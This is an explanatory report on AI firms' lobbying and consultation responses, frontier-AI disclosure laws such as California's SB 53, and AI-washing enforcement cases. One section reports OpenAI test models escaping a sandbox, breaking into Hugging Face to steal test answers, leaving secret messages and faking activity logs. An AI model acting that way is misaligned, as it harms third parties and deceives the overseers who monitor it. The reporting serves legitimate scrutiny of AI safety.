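| Exempt general-purpose systems whose makers rule out high-risk uses, regularly assess misuse and act against it, even if they have reason to expect some | The enacted law dropped this scheme and gave general-purpose models their own chapter |
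| Drop an amendment that would make systems high-risk if their output could pass as human or authentic | The amendment is in neither Parliament's text nor the enacted law, which relies on labelling |
| Allow safety updates without a new official assessment | The enacted law has no general exception for safety updates |
| Exclude low-stakes help, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | The enacted law generally exempts uses that do not materially influence a decision |

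Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." That is largely true of the second and fourth requests, but the documents do not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. In October 2022 the US government warned that the proposed duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" for makers of general-purpose AI, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November then changed the debate. Its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out.

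OpenAI did not dispute the paper's contents. It told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for an overview of how it deployed its systems safely. It said it had commented on the draft of the Act at the time, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. A spokesperson added that the company supported the later decision to put "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large amounts of data) in a separate category.

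Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". This is a little unfair, because OpenAI did propose making misuse assessments a legal condition of the exemption. But by its own account OpenAI already met that condition, so it would have had to change little.

OpenAI also reasonably objected to a clause in the draft that denied the exemption to any provider with "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. The clause could have rewarded companies for not looking for misuse.

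The Commission's record of a March 31, 2023 meeting contains a more direct capability claim. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told officials that instructions could make the model refuse to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. That was true, but researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals with the right prompts. An official who read only the record might have thought the problem was solved. However, the Commission's note-taker chose the wording, and OpenAI may have mentioned the limits during the meeting.

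### Four responses to the White House

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official collection, contains 10,068 responses. Respondents knew what the administration wanted to hear, because the notice referred to sustaining America's "AI dominance" and Vice President JD Vance had just told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

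Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6. OpenAI (2025) followed a week later, on the same day as Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta shared its response with the newsletter Platformer, which quoted it in *America crafts an AI action plan*.

| Company | Near-term capabilities | National security | Rules it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US industry is approaching AGI | China could manipulate DeepSeek's models to cause harm | A voluntary federal scheme and protection from state laws |
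| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" could arrive in late 2026 or 2027 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, stolen models and smuggled chips | Federal testing of models and tighter chip exports |
| Google | Rapid advances, including progress toward AGI | The government should be able to test models for weapons and cyber risks | Federal law overriding state laws on frontier models; no developer liability for customers' misuse |
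| Meta | No forecast in the passages quoted | Restricting open models would help China | No export controls on open models |

Anthropic was more cautious about dates in its response to the White House than in its post about it. The response said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the post, this became "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which replaces a possibility with an expectation and leaves out most of 2027. Yet the response also opens with an unqualified prediction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Under Anthropic's definition, such a system would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment.

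OpenAI did the reverse, using a stronger term with officials than with the public. Its response used the phrase "access and benefit from AGI" to describe a freedom, while the matching sentence in OpenAI (2025), a public post from the same day, has "AI as it advances". Altman had already written in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, so the company wasn't hiding anything in the post, but it evidently thought "AGI" would suit officials better.

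Some of the responses' factual claims can be checked, and one of OpenAI's appears to be wrong. OpenAI told the White House that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4 was $30 per million input tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 at launch in May 2024, a sixfold drop, and $2.50 from August, a twelvefold drop. The figure of 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model that was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. Altman had used the same figure in a blog post the month before, so the response probably repeated his mistake.

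Anthropic's most striking claim was that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. A company trying to sell a model to the government has some reason not to admit this, but the admission also supported Anthropic's request for federal testing. The response left out Anthropic's conclusion, in its public safety report, that the model was far enough below the company's own danger threshold to need no stricter safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that exercises with US and British government institutes had validated the finding, but the footnote links to the launch post for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

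Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered most of the questions it was asked about making biological weapons, even openly malicious ones. Anthropic didn't say how many questions it asked or compare R1 with other models. It conceded that R1 had no dangerous capabilities that bore directly on national security. The finding concerned whether R1 would answer, not how much its answers would help an attacker.

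Anthropic's forecast for electricity looks high. It projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take clusters drawing about five gigawatts. In November 2026 the largest data centre in Epoch AI's ranking had reached about one gigawatt. A developer could link several sites, so the projection might still come true, but Anthropic made it while asking the government to speed up permits for power plants.

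### Less about safety than in public

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found that talk of safety and risk dominated OpenAI's public documents. The company's response to the White House was different. Platformer counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's responses and not at all in Meta's. The word actually appears at least three times in OpenAI's response, but only in the name of a federal institute and in a request about foreign rules and standards bodies.

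In a consultation response to the White House, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. About three weeks later, researchers at Google DeepMind published a long paper on how to prevent severe harm from AGI, which they thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. The two documents are compatible, since a company can study a danger and still think that policymakers overrate it. But an official who read only the consultation response would not have learned how seriously Google's own researchers took the danger.

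Meta's position changed with the administration. In March 2024, under President Biden, Meta (2024) told another federal agency that it had sometimes decided not to release tools because the risks were too high. It urged the agency to work with NIST, the federal standards institute, to standardise tests so that companies could measure risk against common thresholds. A year later, Meta devoted most of its response to the benefits of open models. It also asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The risks had not disappeared in a year, so the change is better evidence of how Meta judged the politics in Washington than of anything about its models.

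A consultation response can also show that a company wanted something its executives later deny wanting. In March 2025 OpenAI supported "government offtake and guarantees" to help finance AI infrastructure, meaning that the state would promise to buy computing power or back loans. In November, after a public row, Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". The response was about the whole industry and stressed the needs of newcomers, while Altman was writing only about OpenAI. But OpenAI would presumably have qualified for the support too, since it builds data centres.

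The government published its plan in July 2025. According to Georgetown Law, the plan made a vague but firm commitment to deregulation, for which the industry had lobbied heavily, but did not mention fair use, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had raised. Anthropic announced that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own response. Such announcements are poor evidence of influence, because with 10,068 responses, almost any plan would have reflected at least one of them.

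### Letters on California's bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. On August 21, 2024, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It also wrote that its work with experts on biological and cyber threats pointed to a potential for serious misuse of AI capabilities, perhaps in as little as one to three years.

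The forecast has since gained some support. In May 2025, nine months after the letter, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. However, this was Anthropic's own judgment, and the company had not established that the model would give such help.

On the same day OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill, in which it argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. OpenAI nevertheless used it in its response to the White House as an example of the state rules from which companies needed protection. (A later bill, SB 53, did become law.)

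OpenAI has recently told governments more about what its models can do. In 2022, it argued that its systems should not count as high-risk merely because of their capabilities. In a 2026 post on European rules, it described working with EU and national agencies since May to equip them with its "most advanced cyber models", and it presented strong hacking-related skills as a help to defenders. OpenAI now has a reason to stress its models' power in Europe because it is offering them to the authorities.

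### Standards bodies

Laws such as the AI Act require systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but leave the details to technical standards. A company that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. The engineers who write the standard therefore help decide how accurate and robust an AI system has to be.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in 2021. Companies mainly contribute staff, who write text and comment on other people's drafts. Their contributions to NIST are more varied, and include comments on drafts, technical advice and access to models for testing. Companies also lobby about standards. Google urged the US government to align its policy with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Google's cloud business already advertises that it complies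 with this standard. OpenAI asked the government to keep representing "American company interests" in standards bodies.

NIST publishes its drafts for free, and often the comments on them too. But JTC 21's members negotiate over working drafts in private, and the public can normally comment only once a draft is nearly finished. A standard on quality management reached that stage in October 2025, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

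Money is one reason for the secrecy. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that standards organisations fund their work partly by charging for access to the finished texts. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public interest requires free access to standards that support EU law, and two international standards bodies have responded by bringing their own case.

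Researchers have found good reasons to suspect corporate influence, but little direct proof. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that EU law requires standards organisations to encourage small companies, consumer groups and environmental groups to take part. But membership takes a lot of time and money, and *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that some people regard broad participation as an illusion. JTC 21 can also adopt texts from an international committee that has been writing AI standards since 2018, so some important decisions may have been made before the European debate began.

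Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. That shows who could influence the standards, but a researcher would need the successive drafts and the comments on each to show that a company weakened a standard.

Those papers would also be useful evidence about capabilities. When an engineer tells the committee that no current model can pass a proposed test, the claim is specific, and the competitors' engineers who hear it may well know if it is false.

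### Is it hypocrisy to ask for regulation and oppose a rule?

In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. After TIME published the 2022 paper, critics accused OpenAI of asking for regulation in public and resisting it in private.

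A company can support regulation in general and oppose a particular rule without contradicting itself. General support is also almost useless as evidence. *AI Regulation in the European Union* found that every type of respondent to the EU's 2020 consultation favoured regulation in some form, though businesses preferred laxer rules than the others did. A more useful test is whether a company names a binding rule it would accept and still supports that rule when legislators might adopt it.

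OpenAI's 2022 paper does fairly well on this test because the company objected to particular clauses, gave reasons and suggested replacements. The paper also came eight months before Altman's testimony, and OpenAI wrote it before releasing ChatGPT or GPT-4.

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It asked California to weaken SB 1047's enforcement before giving the amended bill lukewarm support, and it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It told the White House it would accept mandatory testing only if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It pressed most firmly for limits on chip exports, which mainly hurt its Chinese competitors.

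Google has been more consistent. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate, but recommended a proportionate approach that built on existing rules. Google asked the White House for much the same approach five years later.

OpenAI's later record is harder to defend. When it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that the federal government should set the rules. Seven months later it asked the federal government for protection from state laws and a scheme that companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Fortune (2025) wrote that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times over the years, but times have changed". In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous, although the kind of licensing agency he proposed in his 2023 testimony could have required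 such approval. He may have changed his mind, or decided that the new administration would never agree to licences. Either way, his 2023 testimony is no longer a reliable guide to what OpenAI wants.

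## What must frontier developers now report by law?

Some governments now require AI companies to disclose information instead of relying on voluntary disclosure. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | What the company reports | Who receives it | What the public can read | Penalty for falsehood |
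|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public; the state's emergency office for incidents and internal use | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions; anonymous incident data from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | The public; the Department of Financial Services for incidents | Frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
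| AI Act (EU) | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents, summary of training data | The EU's AI Office; the public for training data | The training-data summary, and safety summaries in some cases | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AB 2013 (California) | Twelve kinds of information about training data | The public | Everything reported | None of its own; the state could sue under its unfair competition law |

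### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

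A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, but the company sets the thresholds itself. The company can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A large developer that releases a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card, the safety report that most large developers already published with new models. The documents may therefore look the same, but a company can now be fined for omitting the summary or breaking its own framework.

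Large developers must also summarize any assessments of the risks from using their models internally and send the summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries, which may be the most informative reports because a company's strongest models are often unreleased.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could apply to an interview or a launch post. But exaggerating how well a model writes code doesn't violate the ban.

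The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators amended the bill to add that exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though one release could involve several violations. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but not face a fine under it.

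### New York and the EU

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's law, for example by defining large developers by revenue rather than computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

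The Department of Financial Services will receive those reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write further rules as broad. That power could matter more than the deadline, because officials may be able to demand the details that outsiders need, whereas California's incident form requires little more than a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. New York's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

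The EU's rules cover more models because they presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter send their safety framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The model report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, in more detail than a system card usually does.

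Outsiders see much less, because signatories need to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can impose a fine of the same size for a false answer to its questions.

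### xAI's lawsuit over training data

AB 2013 covers far more companies than SB 53 but requires less of them. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 items, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the company bought or licensed it.

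A high-level summary won't settle many disputes about what a model has memorised. If a developer writes that it used "publicly available web pages", an author still does not know whether those pages included a pirated copy of a novel. A statement that the company used no copyrighted books would be more useful, because a researcher could test it by trying to get the model to reproduce passages from them.

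xAI sued to overturn the law on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argues that it violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, PPC Land (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. To do better, xAI might have had to show the court which of its own secrets a summary would reveal, at least in a sealed filing.

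xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The free-speech organisation behind Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about such systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, which also favours the law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply. That weakens any claim that compliance is impossible, but a company could comply by revealing very little.

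### Did OpenAI break its own safety rules?

SB 53 faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53.

The dispute is about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous models. According to Nolan, the framework requires safeguards to prevent a model with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, but the Midas Project found no sign that the company had applied those safeguards before release.

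OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included that interpretation in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

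Some language in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is awkward for this defence. The company advertises a model that can "take on long-running tasks" and make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". It also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, showing "proficiency in autonomous operations". This doesn't prove that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI uses the term, since a model might work for hours on a program and still be unable to run a cyberattack alone.

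A bigger weakness is that OpenAI treated two uncertain abilities differently. It put the model in the high-risk category for hacking because it could not rule out that the model belonged there. But it left out the autonomy safeguards because it lacked evidence of long-range autonomy, even though it told Nolan that it has no definitive test for that ability and relies on proxies.

If the case reached court, the good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI. The exception covers false statements, but SB 53 separately penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, with no such exception. A sincere misreading of its framework could therefore excuse OpenAI's statements about compliance but not the release itself. OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by rewriting the ambiguous passage before the launch and publishing its reasons for the change within 30 days.

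The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nine months later, it sued OpenAI over something much more serious.

### An attack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, one of them unreleased. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), researchers had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

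OpenAI apparently did not have to report the attack to California. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth has three conditions: the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the episode must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the first two conditions, and that the third was the hardest to satisfy because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. New York and Illinois define incidents in the same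 words.

Snow's answer may have been premature. Later in August, a report on the incident by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Faking logs is good evidence of deception, so the case for a mandatory report is stronger now than when the state publicly rejected it. The third condition is still doubtful, but an AI agent attacking a company without human oversight is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists.

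Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that similar attacks in future may not be.

Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in July that "a plain reading" suggested they had, because they had worked over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question. Less than a month later, a second Fortune story (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that a different model, Astra, had hit a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on it. OpenAI was evidently willing to use its highest level, but this does not show that it was right to leave the earlier models out.

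### What the attorney general obtained instead

California Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

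The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own policies. SB 53 was written to punish similar wrongs, but the older laws have advantages for the state because they aren't limited to catastrophic risk and judges have applied them for decades.

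The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. This allegation is stronger than most because it describes something OpenAI told the plaintiff directly, and OpenAI could easily disprove it if it were false. However, "lost control" may be Bonta's phrase, and it could cover anything from a brief connection to the internet to an attack on another company. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents.

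Securities law has also produced disclosures that SB 53 did not require. Anthropic's prospectus described break-ins by the company's models that, according to Mission Local, fell outside SB 53.

There is no official incident summary yet. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual report that anonymises and combines the incidents, so readers will probably be unable to match an incident to a company's public claims. If the office reports no incidents, that will be evidence that the threshold is high, not that the companies behaved safely. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

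California may soon toughen its AI law. OpenAI once fought the law but has now asked the state to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. On November 18, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

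*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. It concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate those claims and more information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports.

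### More reliable promises, or vaguer ones?

A ban on false statements should make safety claims more reliable, because a company can now be fined for breaking a promise. It also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, or none beyond what the law requires. A developer that pledges to "run test X before every release" can be caught skipping the test, but it is almost never possible to show that a developer broke a pledge to "take appropriate measures".

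The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute offers some support for the first effect. The Midas Project could compare a binding promise with an actual release, and OpenAI answered with a specific account of its reasoning that others could criticise. The system card was also more carefully worded than chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the model was the first to hit the "high" category for cybersecurity. The card stated that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of this and was taking a precaution. But AI companies were already hedging like this in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law may not be the reason.

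There is more evidence that promises have weakened, but that trend also started before the law. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The same version lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, without a fixed threshold. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex thus depends on an ability that its framework gives outsiders no way to measure.

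In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The following February, it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a promise to hold back models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic said that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. Fear of fines is a less likely motive, since the company had already put its legal commitments in the SB 53 framework. The new policy also committed Anthropic to disclosing more of its findings through regular risk reports.

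Anyone who accuses Anthropic of breaking a safety promise therefore needs to check which document contains it. Breaking a promise in the compliance framework could bring a fine, but breaking one in the voluntary policy would matter under SB 53 mainly if Anthropic had made misleading statements about it.

OpenAI may provide a better test, because The Next Web reports that it is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, and SB 53 requires it to publish its reasons for any material change. Researchers should look first at the passage on safeguards against misaligned models. If OpenAI defines long-range autonomy and names a test for it, the law will have helped produce a promise that outsiders can check. Adding more conditions without defining them would make the next dispute even harder to settle.

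## Which false capability claims have been exposed, and by what evidence?

US authorities have acted against several companies for AI washing, or overstating how much a product uses AI or what that AI can do. The SEC brought its first two cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia claimed to use AI to predict which companies and trends would succeed, and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". They paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026).

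Many AI-washing cases end in settlements. The company accepts an order, and the agency publishes its account of the facts without having to prove it to a judge. That account is often well founded, because the agency can demand internal documents. But a company may settle because a trial would cost more than the penalty.

### The people behind Presto's drive-throughs

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled SEC order dated January 14, found that Presto had falsely claimed the product eliminated human order taking. The claim appeared in five registration statements, the type of document for which US law sets the strictest liability, filed between October 2022 and May 2023.

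The first version of Presto's own software turned the driver's speech into text. Workers, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order, and the software then read a confirmation aloud. A driver who heard only the synthetic voice could easily have believed that no person was involved, so placing an order was not a good test of the claim.

Presto also gave investors a misleading statistic. It reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, which measured how often the restaurant's own staff did not have to step in. This could be mistaken for the share of orders that the AI handled alone, but it ignored the workers abroad.

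Presto's later filings corrected the record in stages:

| Date | Document | What Presto stated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to January 2023 | Investor presentations | "Automated order completion" of 95% to 99% at its largest customer |
| August 2023 | Public claim | Over 95% of orders taken without any human intervention |
| October 11, 2023 | Annual report | Off-site workers enter, review and correct orders |
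| November 17, 2023 | Prospectus supplement | Over 70% of orders need a human agent |
| December 14, 2023 | Form 8-K | About 70% at a few pilot sites, and every order at other sites using Presto's own software |

In November, Presto Automation's *Prospectus Supplement* (2023) put the share of orders needing an agent at "over 70%". Reporters noticed, and Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* compared the figure with the August claim. But the figure still made the product look better than it was, because "over 70%" would be true even if the share were close to 100%. Only Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), four weeks later, made clear that the figure came from the pilot sites. The same document gives an average non-intervention rate of 85%, so by then Presto was falling short of 95% even by its own generous definition.

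An attentive reader could have learned about the workers 15 months before the SEC's order. But the SEC found that Presto made all three corrections after learning that it was under investigation, so the filings might have stayed wrong without one.

Presto's managers had known the truth for much longer. In January 2022, one manager wrote that accuracy was "not a major concern" with people in the loop. A year later, another complained that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was an exaggeration, since the software did transcribe the orders, but it was more accurate than the registration statements.

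The false claims got into Presto's filings partly because the company had no established process for drafting or checking them, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. Presto had also gone public by merging with a listed shell company, so no bank had underwritten an initial public offering, and the filings lacked one of the checks that usually give people reason to trust a registration statement.

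The SEC also objected to Presto's descriptions of "our technology". Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on software from another company, Hi Auto. Presto had mentioned Hi Auto as a partner in a press release, but investors could not have known that Hi Auto supplied all of the voice AI. The high completion rates in the 2022 presentations also came from Hi Auto, and Presto had not checked them independently.

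The number of workers mattered to investors because Presto had to pay the workers. In the November supplement, Presto told investors that it expected to make money at the restaurant level once half of the orders needed no agent. The SEC ordered the company to commit no further violations and took its poor finances into account. The SEC imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors.

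### Nate's automation rate

Nate was a start-up that promised its shopping app would complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. In pitch materials, its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that Nate was "able to transact online without human intervention". He raised more than $40 million.

Federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked consistently.

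Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the figures were a trade secret. If so, most of Nate's staff could not have corrected the claim, and an investor who interviewed them might have been reassured.

Trying the app would not have helped investors much either. According to Quinn Emanuel, the government alleges that Nate prioritized investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly. Saniger also quoted a "success" rate of 93% to 97%. Like Presto's statistic, that figure could be accurate without measuring automation, because a purchase completed by a contractor is also a success.

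Unlike Presto, Nate was a private company and filed no annual reports. The first public challenge that Quinn Emanuel mentions was a June 2022 news article. Saniger responded that people handled only certain tasks, such as payment risks and unusual purchases. Nate collapsed a year later.

These allegations remain unproven. Saniger pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. The SEC's parallel civil suit moved more slowly because Saniger had to be served in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settle.

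### A text detector and a weapons scanner

The FTC's two main cases concerned how well a product worked. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's analysis of the proposed settlement, reports that the underlying model correctly classified AI-written text outside academia only about 53% of the time.

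Workado's customers were mostly marketers, students and other writers, and it claimed to have trained the detector on material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that Workado had instead trained it on the abstracts of scholarly articles. The 98% figure might therefore have been roughly right for abstracts. But of 100 AI-written marketing texts, a tool with 98% accuracy should miss about two, and this one would have missed about 47.

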